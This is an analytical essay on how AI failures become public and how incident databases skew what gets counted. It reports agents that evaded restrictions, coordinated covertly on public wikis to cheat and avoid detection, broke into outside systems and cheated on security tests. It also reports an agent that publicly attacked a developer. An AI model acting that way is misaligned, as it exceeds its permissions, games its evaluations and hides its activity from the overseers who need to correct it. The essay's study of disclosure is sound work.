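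Failures inside Chinese AI laboratories are the hardest to judge from outside. Drivers will notice 100 taxis blocking a ring road and call the police under any government, but an agent's escape from a test may be seen only by the company's own engineers. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no escapes, failed to notice them, told a ministry in confidence, or was ordered to keep quiet.

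## How recent AI incidents came to light

Failures inside American laboratories are also hard to see from outside, but a series of breakouts became public in the summer of 2026. Companies announced some of them within days. In two other cases, a company knew for weeks but didn't tell the public until reporters had the story.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had been edited only about 20 times in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 24 May 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents began posting on it. The researchers who later found the posts think OpenAI had given the agents hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not write on it. The agents found ways to write anyway, and made roughly 17,000 posts under more than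 3,700 names. They traded answers and advice on how to cheat, get around their restrictions and avoid detection.

On 2 June, a moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the busiest period to the week from 16 June, when the agents made about 13,000 edits and kept backup copies of pages they expected to lose. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a brief flurry at the start of July. The visits are circumstantial evidence of when OpenAI found out, but they are the best public evidence available. It would be quite a coincidence if the agents had stopped for some other reason.

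Nobody else connected the posts with OpenAI for another two months. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, four researchers went looking for traces that other agents might have left on the internet. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that they had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. They found the wiki in late August. About half the usernames suggested a link with OpenAI, and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue would have been enough alone, since anyone can invent a username and many companies use Microsoft's cloud.

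The researchers gave their report to Reuters before publishing it on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, added information that was not available on the web. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to investigate its agents' activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

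OpenAI disputed much of this. It told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share the report. It called the claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation "false". It said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face, so a report on the Hugging Face attack would not have covered it. It also rejected an outside expert's description of the agents' tampering with the site as attempted hacking.

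OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the next day. In a statement reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, mainly as a research question and had written it up in technical publications. It considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared". It had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach and disclosed it much faster. OpenAI conceded that its practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, points out that OpenAI did not say in the statement when it had learned of the wiki.

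The explanation could be true. Willison, a software developer, could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up something that anyone could read on the public internet. A company that files an incident under research has no deadline for publishing it, so weeks can pass without anyone deciding to hide it. But Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard would not explain a refusal as easily as it explains a delay.

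Nolan's account of the Reuters story goes further than the story. She writes that unnamed OpenAI employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. In the story, Seetharaman and Satter do not identify their sources as employees, and the resistance they describe was to a wider investigation. The claim that OpenAI knew and did not disclose is well supported, because the company explained in a statement why it had not. The claim about its lawyers depends on anonymous sources whom the company contradicts.

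The researchers published their own report, so the public would probably have heard about the wiki without Reuters. Reuters mainly contributed evidence from inside the company. The researchers could see from the site's records that someone at OpenAI had visited, but not what that person told anyone or what managers decided to do about it.

Publication also led more people to search. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the published data to his own AI agent and started finding other sites with similar posts, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Five days after the first story, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. All the investigators they spoke to had found more than ten new sites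 (one counted 18 and another 23), but Reuters could not check every claim. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. Most of the finds that volunteers reported to Axios were a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not yet traced most of those to any company.

OpenAI filed a confidential report with the EU's AI Office, but that report could not have started this search, because volunteers would have had nothing to compare with other websites. The report also did not help the people whose site the agents had taken over. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch, although DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

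### Gemini and three real companies

In May 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, gave Google's Gemini a hacking exercise. Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company's software without internet access, but the test had a live connection by mistake. The fictional company also had the same name as a real one. Gemini got into protected systems at three real companies. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google says the model stopped each time it identified the targets as real, and that it did no damage.

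Irregular has said it told all the laboratories concerned in late July. Google made no announcement. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them an example of misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge and the Journal, quotes the company as calling the episode "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately". She added that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. She did not explain why a model that broke into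 other companies' systems did not count as misaligned.

Part of this defence is reasonable. The three companies most needed to know, and they did. Once Irregular had corrected its tests, a public announcement would not have made them any safer. The weak part is Google's use of a category to justify its silence. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki because it counted that incident as misalignment, which it published as research, while Google kept quiet about Gemini because it did not count that incident as misalignment. A company that decides both how to classify an incident and which classes to announce can justify keeping quiet about almost any incident.

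Anthropic had a very similar problem with the same testing company, Irregular, and handled it differently. PBS reported that after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic nor the targets had noticed them before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected companies on Monday, 27 July, and published its findings that Thursday. Anthropic did not name the affected companies.

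The two companies' public accounts came seven weeks apart, although they described similar events. Anthropic may have been more willing to publish because it had found the problem itself and OpenAI had just received the worst of the press coverage. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the other laboratories in late July, so Anthropic's search could well have led to the warning Google received. Neither company has confirmed that sequence.

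Google's silence also delayed a less alarming explanation of the breaches. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each seemed to have lost control of a model, whereas Irregular, the vendor, says the breaches were all part of one issue with its tests. Constantin's outlet had linked three of the four breaches to Irregular in August, and the fourth supports her view that the common cause was poor supervision of a supplier. The breaches were still not harmless, because the models entered real companies' systems.

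### When companies, governments and victims came first

The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim announced it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI says it disclosed the incident "the very next day", but Willison's dates imply that it took two days.

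The quick disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face looks less impressive given what OpenAI later revealed. At a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August, the company said that the agents had used an internal message board throughout May and June to share ideas about cheating, and had eventually worked out how to reach the internet. Staff noticed that escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Disclosure took a day or two counting from the discovery of the attack, but longer counting from the escape that staff had already seen. Reporters were also pressing by then. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that Reuters had reported on 31 July that OpenAI was investigating further escapes.

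OpenAI also brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate the attack. Nolan reports that the company limited their inquiry to roughly the week around the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. The inquiry excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own computers, which continued after that week. The researchers could examine records that reporters would not see, but OpenAI decided what they could investigate.

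Governments found some problems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced on 21 July that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as doing something prohibited or outside the scope of the task to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of test runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These were hazards, because cheating in a test harmed nobody. The institute could publish a rate because it counted the runs in which nothing went wrong as well as the failures, whereas a reporter with a leaked account of one breakout can't calculate one.

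*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". As the portal's owner, the government was presumably in the best position, apart from OpenAI, to notice the intruder, but it held the evidence for three months without detecting the breach.

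Journalists deserve the most credit for exposing Meta's chatbot rules. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out how the company's chatbots could behave. The rules allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. A parent who found such a conversation could have complained about it, but without the document, neither the parent nor an outside tester could have known that Meta's rules permitted it.

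The sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came to light without a leak because Grok posted them publicly on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear nearly naked. The people in the photographs could find the results, and they and other users complained on X straight away. Reuters watched for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, at least 21 of which Grok fully carried out. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

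The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to emerge. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the wrongly accused parents, began to see that their cases were alike. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, warned in a memo that it had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. That August the National Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the government, published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families.

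After the report, two journalists, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL, kept uncovering new documents and victims from 2018 on, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, questioned ministers. They relied on each other, because the journalists could publish what the MPs learned from ministers and the MPs could ask about the journalists' findings. Palmen's memo became public only in 2020. The public also learned about the algorithm that year, well after it had learned about the injustice, when the data protection authority reported that the tax authority had used nationality in a discriminatory way, including in a system that automatically selected risky applications.

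### Nine cases side by side

The lags below are measured from when the organisation responsible apparently learned of the failure to when the public did. In the Dutch case, that organisation is the tax authority.

| Case | First to notice | First to publish | Disclosure lag | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, 2026 | The wiki's moderator, then OpenAI | Outside researchers and Reuters, on the same day | About 11 weeks, counting from 21 June | EU AI Act, arguably; confidential |
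| Gemini in three companies' systems, 2026 | Irregular, perhaps after Anthropic's warning | Wall Street Journal | About 7 weeks | EU AI Act, arguably; confidential |
| Claude in three organisations' systems, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Days | EU AI Act, arguably; confidential |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 1–2 days for OpenAI, or longer from the earlier escape | EU AI Act, arguably; confidential |
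| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Probably OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear; the government learned about 3 months after the breach | No AI-specific duty in Australia |
| Cheating in UK government tests, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute | Not applicable | None |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reuters, from an internal document | Reuters | Unknown; Meta had approved the rules itself | None |
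| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Victims and other users of X | The same users | Days at most | Child abuse images only, to a US clearing house |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and their lawyer | National Ombudsman | 5 months from the internal warning; longer from the first complaints | None specific to algorithms |

Reporters were the first outsiders to spot the problem only at Meta. In the other cases, someone else had noticed earlier. In the two cases with the longest known lags in 2026, the companies themselves, OpenAI and Google, already knew. Both had given no sign that they planned to publish the facts, but confirmed them within a day of the first story. Making public what others have already detected is a narrower role than supporters of a free press often have in mind, but still an important one, because it ended the companies' silence.

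Anthropic searched for failures it could have left undiscovered and published what it found, which gives some support to the view that companies will come forward by themselves. However, it published while the whole industry was under scrutiny, and it is unclear whether it would have done so otherwise. None of the nine cases clearly became public because of a reporting duty, but they are a weak test of such duties because several are new and reports under the European one are confidential.

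The Grok and Dutch benefits cases were the only ones in which large numbers of victims knew they had been harmed, and in both, the victims were the first to complain. Women on X could see the pictures and the account that had posted them, so the scandal spread within days. Dutch parents each received letters from an office that explained little, and they needed a lawyer to find out how much their cases had in common.

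### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud has examined the same question with far more cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, and read the press coverage and legal documents to identify who first exposed each fraud.

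Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies' own managers did not reveal, the media 13%, and industry regulators and other government agencies another 13%. Auditors, whose job is to check companies' accounts, exposed only 10%, and the SEC, which polices the stock market, only 7%. Others, including financial analysts, short-sellers, customers and competitors, exposed the rest. Dyck and colleagues concluded that detecting fraud takes many different groups.

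AI failures in 2025 and 2026 were also exposed by a mix of people, many of whom had no formal responsibility for finding them. The researchers who found DseWiki, a German wiki, did something similar to short-sellers, who search public records for signs that a company is in trouble because they profit when its share price falls. But nobody stood to make money that way from DseWiki, and the search depended on a few people being curious and having the time.

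Financial rewards made employees much more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money it recovers. This applies to much of the healthcare industry because the government pays so many of its bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. An insider who tells a reporter about an AI breakout takes similar risks, usually for no payment, which helps explain why the sources in the wiki story were anonymous.

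The media's 13% share may not hold for AI disclosures. Fraud eventually shows up in a company's accounts, and shareholders who lose money have a reason to sue, but a breakout may leave no trace outside the developer's logs. The share also depends on whether a researcher credits a leaked document to the employee or to the newspaper. A study of who revealed an incident first would leave out much of the reporting in the wiki case, because reporters were establishing that OpenAI had known.

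### Why the table can't give a rate

The press published first, alone or with others, in three of nine cases (33%), but this share depends on how a case is defined. If the breaches involving Claude and Gemini count as one incident, because both came from the same fault in Irregular's tests, then Anthropic published it first and the press published first in two of eight cases (25%). If each organisation that the two models entered counts separately, the press published first in five of 13 cases (38%).

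The cases also influenced one another. OpenAI's announcement came soon after Hugging Face's and led Anthropic to search its records, and the same attack prompted the researchers to look for the agents they eventually found on the wiki. If Hugging Face had kept quiet in July, several other rows might be missing. Even nine independent cases would be too few to estimate how often the press is first to publish an AI failure. If the press had been first to publish three of nine cases drawn at random from all publicly known AI failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

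The nine cases in the table were picked by hand. They include the best-documented breakouts of 2026 and others that became public in different ways, so the variety in the table partly reflects how the cases were chosen. Adding ten more chatbot scandals that users had posted online would make victims look like the main source of disclosures, and adding ten more sets of government test results would do the same for regulators. The table therefore can't show how often companies stay silent. A single case is still enough to disprove a sweeping claim, as Google's conduct does for the claim that companies always disclose a breakout once they know about it.

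Dyck and colleagues avoided much of this problem by setting a rule for which frauds to include before counting who had exposed them. Someone could do the same for AI by tracing every entry in an incident database for a given year to its first discoverer. This would show what share of the recorded failures each type of discoverer found, but it would leave out failures that never became known.

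## Which failures the news misses

Hidden failures matter to researchers because they probably differ from the known ones, which would make an incident database a small and unrepresentative sample. News suffers from selection bias, the distortion that arises when some kinds of event are more likely than others to be recorded.

Mengesha and colleagues think a database is most likely to pick up an incident that is sudden, dramatic and new, with a victim who speaks English and has the means to draw attention to it, such as a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. They consider discrimination cases that go to court moderately likely to be picked up, along with incidents related to terrorism, which governments may keep quiet. They rank slow, diffuse harm to poor or remote people in an unregulated industry as least likely. This ranking is a judgement, and the evidence is much better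 for some parts of it than for others.

### Sudden harm and slow harm

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. It gives each incident one code for the main harm to the child. The codes included sexualisation (316 incidents), sexual exploitation (131), addiction or compulsive use (79) and desensitisation (none).

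Dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that AI sexualises four times as many children as it makes dependent.

Two of the study's cases show the difference. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. That case had a date, a place and an obvious mistake. In the other case, a 14-year-old formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The attachment was recorded as an incident because he died. A teenager who forms a similar attachment and survives will probably never appear in a database. Since the study contains only reported incidents, it can't show how many such teenagers there are.

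### Film stars, shift workers and famous companies

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in the OECD's monitor. The monitor's software had tagged 600 American incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 as affecting workers, based on 6,744 news reports, or about 11 per incident. It labelled 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all incidents in the monitor. In arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%. The Hollywood strikes, whose demands included controls over the licensing of creative work, produced many articles. The monitor had few or no incidents affecting workers in food and drink, construction and hospitality.

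Ledford suspects that relying on news overrepresents entertainment, because actors are famous and their unions know how to deal with reporters. But generative AI may also threaten actors more than bricklayers, and Ledford had no independent count of the workers harmed in each industry. The study therefore shows that coverage is concentrated but doesn't prove that it is out of proportion to the harm.

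The AI Incident Database had no direct way to filter for workers, so Ledford searched its articles for words such as "hiring" and "workplace". Only 57 of its 721 incidents involved harm at work, and six of those concerned software that sets workers' shifts. The way reporters had written up an incident also affected whether it looked like a labour story.

Back-office systems probably get less coverage than consumer products because their failures are less visible. Someone insulted by a chatbot can post a screenshot, but when scheduling software makes a mistake, a shift worker sees only that next week's hours have changed. This claim rests mostly on reasoning and individual cases, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the algorithm was discovered late.

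The evidence for a bias towards famous companies is also mixed. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for most of the incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's study of listed companies. Editors prefer names that readers recognise, but these companies also have so many users that they would dominate even an unbiased list.

Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what they read. Some use translation software to find stories in other languages, but nobody has measured how many non-English incidents they miss, and researchers who study coverage have often limited themselves to English. A country whose censors delete reports of accidents will also look safer in the database than it is.

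### What editors choose to cover

Even among English-language newspapers, coverage varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify the negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of three kinds of risk. An article could mention more than one.

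| Country | Economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. Some may reflect real differences in harm, but many of the same AI products are sold in all six countries, so editors' priorities probably matter too. Over-reliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions got the least attention, appearing in about 9% of articles overall. Jiao and colleagues expect reporters to miss slow harms like these.

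Politics also affects coverage. Right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, and left-wing ones in 24.9%, but the two groups often meant different things by discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. A simple count of articles about discrimination would combine these different complaints.

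*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a broader study of 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half the articles discussed risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third discussed legal risks and risks to people's rights. Only 7.2% mentioned threats to human existence, and only 1.9% mentioned environmental damage. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential threats more often than left-wing outlets (9.1% compared with 6.8%) and environmental damage less often (0.7% compared with 2.4%).

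Both studies include forecasts and opinion as well as actual events, so they measure what the press worries about more than what has gone wrong. They also leave out most articles behind paywalls. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified. Outside the English-speaking world, the broader study covers only the local English-language press.

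### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm enters the record

A rising count could reflect growth in any of them. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm in the United States can be used to separate them, at least roughly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
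| Conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |

Database entries grew six- to tenfold in a year. On these estimates, harm grew by about two-thirds, because many more people were using chatbots, even though the average conversation became safer. The rest of the increase in entries came from harm being recorded more often. The AI Incident Database had about 0.8 entries per million harmful conversations in 2024 and 3 in 2025, so a harmful conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in 2025.

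The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use was growing while conversations became safer at only about 59%, and the probability that conversations were becoming more dangerous at about 10%. In the remaining simulations, the trends were too flat to classify. The entries are also few and varied, and include lawsuits and safety tests as well as individual deaths.

Separating these causes requires a measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that divides the number of incidents involving self-driving cars by the miles the cars have driven in California without a human. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, the model estimates use from the number of programmers who have bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also adjusts for late reports and uses Google searches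 to track public attention. The mileage figures are a much better measure of use than the bookmarks, and they exist because the state requires companies to report them.

A count of reported failures can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the news reports in the AI Incident Database by topic. Robots were one of the most prominent groups between 2015 and 2018, but coverage of them then dropped sharply, even though factories and warehouses kept using them. By 2019 reporters had moved on to systems that affected more people, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Reports also dipped in 2022, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to a problem with collecting reports and warn against using the database to estimate the total number of incidents.

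TIME describes a similar change. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the database, but incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. Deepfakes have become cheaper to make and more common, but editors also lose interest in failures that keep happening. The fiftieth driverless taxi to hit a parked car would struggle to make the local news, even if the first made the front page.

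Compulsory records don't depend on novelty, so a minor collision requires the same form even after many like it. Alam, Zhang and colleagues, in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, analysed 970 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the earliest dated October 2014. According to Chen and colleagues, self-driving cars have stayed in the news throughout, so the loss of interest is easier to see in coverage of robots.

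The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some have taken up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others have come and gone. A theme's share can shrink even when its number of incidents grows. To use invented numbers, if privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 incidents in one year and 200 of 4,000 a few years later, privacy incidents have doubled while their share has halved. Similarly, the OECD notes on its monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

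### One wiki, several entries

Automated collection adds errors of its own. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents took over in May and June 2026. One, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, dates the start of the takeover to May 2023. Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*, dates it to spring 2024. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), gives no date and combines the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face.

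The OECD already had two entries for that attack, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), from 31 July, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), from 6 August. Counting entries would therefore give five incidents instead of the actual two.

The monitor's methodology may explain these errors. A language model writes each summary from three news articles, which the OECD does not independently verify. News stories often leave out the year (Reuters' first headline about the wiki gave the date only as "this spring"), so the model may have guessed it. The software adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". That could explain the two entries on Hugging Face, which appeared six days apart. Another model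 is supposed to merge entries with similar summaries, but it may keep them separate if one summary gives the year as 2023 and another as 2024. The wrong dates may therefore have contributed to the duplicates.

The AI Incident Database's human editors did better in this case. Their *DSEWiki* page lists one incident, correctly dated 24 May 2026, and groups three reports under it.

Duplicate entries are common enough to distort incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues checked the OECD monitor's 85 matches on chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, four individual cases were left. They still regard the counts in such databases as a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. But duplicates don't make up for missing incidents. An event usually gets several entries because many newspapers covered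 it over many days, so duplication makes the best-known failures look even more common.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

The OECD's *AI Incidents* page acknowledges that the media and academic publications probably cover only a small subset of incidents. Researchers can sometimes estimate how small by comparing two overlapping lists of incidents. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and epidemiologists use the same method to estimate unrecorded cases of a disease.

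Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database lists 200 AI incidents from a given year, another lists 100, and 50 appear in both. The larger database has caught half of the incidents in the smaller one. If it has also caught half of all incidents, there must have been 400:

estimated total = (200 × 100) / 50 = 400

The two databases contain 250 different incidents between them (200 + 100 − 50), which leaves 150 that neither recorded.

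This works only if an incident's appearance on one list makes it no more likely to appear on the other. Lists that draw on the same newspapers don't meet that condition. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and newspapers reported 400 of them. One list includes a random half of the reported incidents, and the other includes a random quarter. The lists will again contain 200 and 100 incidents, and about an eighth of the 400, or 50, will be on both. The estimate is still 400, which is the number of incidents the newspapers reported and leaves out the 600 they didn't. Together the lists contain 250 different incidents, so the estimate implies that 150 are missing from both, when the true number is 750.

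An independent list would give a much better estimate. If 100 incidents came from a random sample of hospital records, with no connection to the press, the larger database would contain only about 20 of them, because it holds 200 of the 1,000 incidents. The estimate would then be (200 × 100) / 20 = 1,000, the true number of incidents.

Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the two newspaper-based databases described half of their shared incidents too differently for a researcher to match them, the apparent overlap would fall from 50 to 25 and the estimate would double to 800. That would be closer to the truth, but only by luck. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so a researcher comparing the two would probably learn more about newspapers than about AI.

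Companies hold some of the best independent lists of AI failures but have good reasons to keep them private. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that a candid record of harm is what a victim's lawyer would want to find. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records, and says this hasn't happened on the scale intended.

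Insurers could compile another list of failures, since customers have a financial reason to report losses that no newspaper would print. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private data from policyholders. The database would still leave out people with no policy to claim on, such as most of those denied a loan by a faulty scoring model.

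### What reporters and users add

News reports often include details that technical records leave out. A test of the weapons detector at the Baltimore school would have recorded a false alarm, an ordinary error. According to Jiao and colleagues, the episode became serious because nobody had to check the alarm before armed police responded. Jiao and colleagues could identify the main harm to the child in all but 112 of their 1,331 incidents, so public accounts usually had enough detail to show what happened to the victim. Allaham and colleagues add that journalists can gain access to the communities that a system has harmed.

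By searching online posts, researchers can also find failures that newsrooms pass over. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They collected 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded all but 183,420. Another scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on how convincing the evidence was, and 895 scored 5 or higher. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

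The most serious incident involved an AI agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts. After a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh made the incident public on his own blog.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, almost fivefold. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so greater attention is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But neither comparison accounts for growth in the use of AI agents. If people were running five times as many agents by March, the number of incidents per agent might not have risen.

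The individual incidents should also be treated with some caution, because about three-quarters received the lowest qualifying score, and people can fake screenshots or mistake an ordinary error for deceit. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, and the model's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers' scores matched each other. This supports the scoring but can't show whether a screenshot is genuine.

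Searching posts on X finds what its users choose to share instead of what editors choose to publish. Many of these users work with AI or follow AI safety, so they know what a misbehaving agent looks like and think to save the evidence. The method is therefore good at finding strange behaviour by coding agents, which few newspapers would cover. It is much less useful for finding faulty credit-scoring models, because a bank's customers never see a transcript they could post.

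## Whether press exposure changes what AI companies do

Even front-page coverage of a failure can change nothing at the company responsible. AI companies don't face elections, so bad publicity has to hurt them in some other way to influence what they do.

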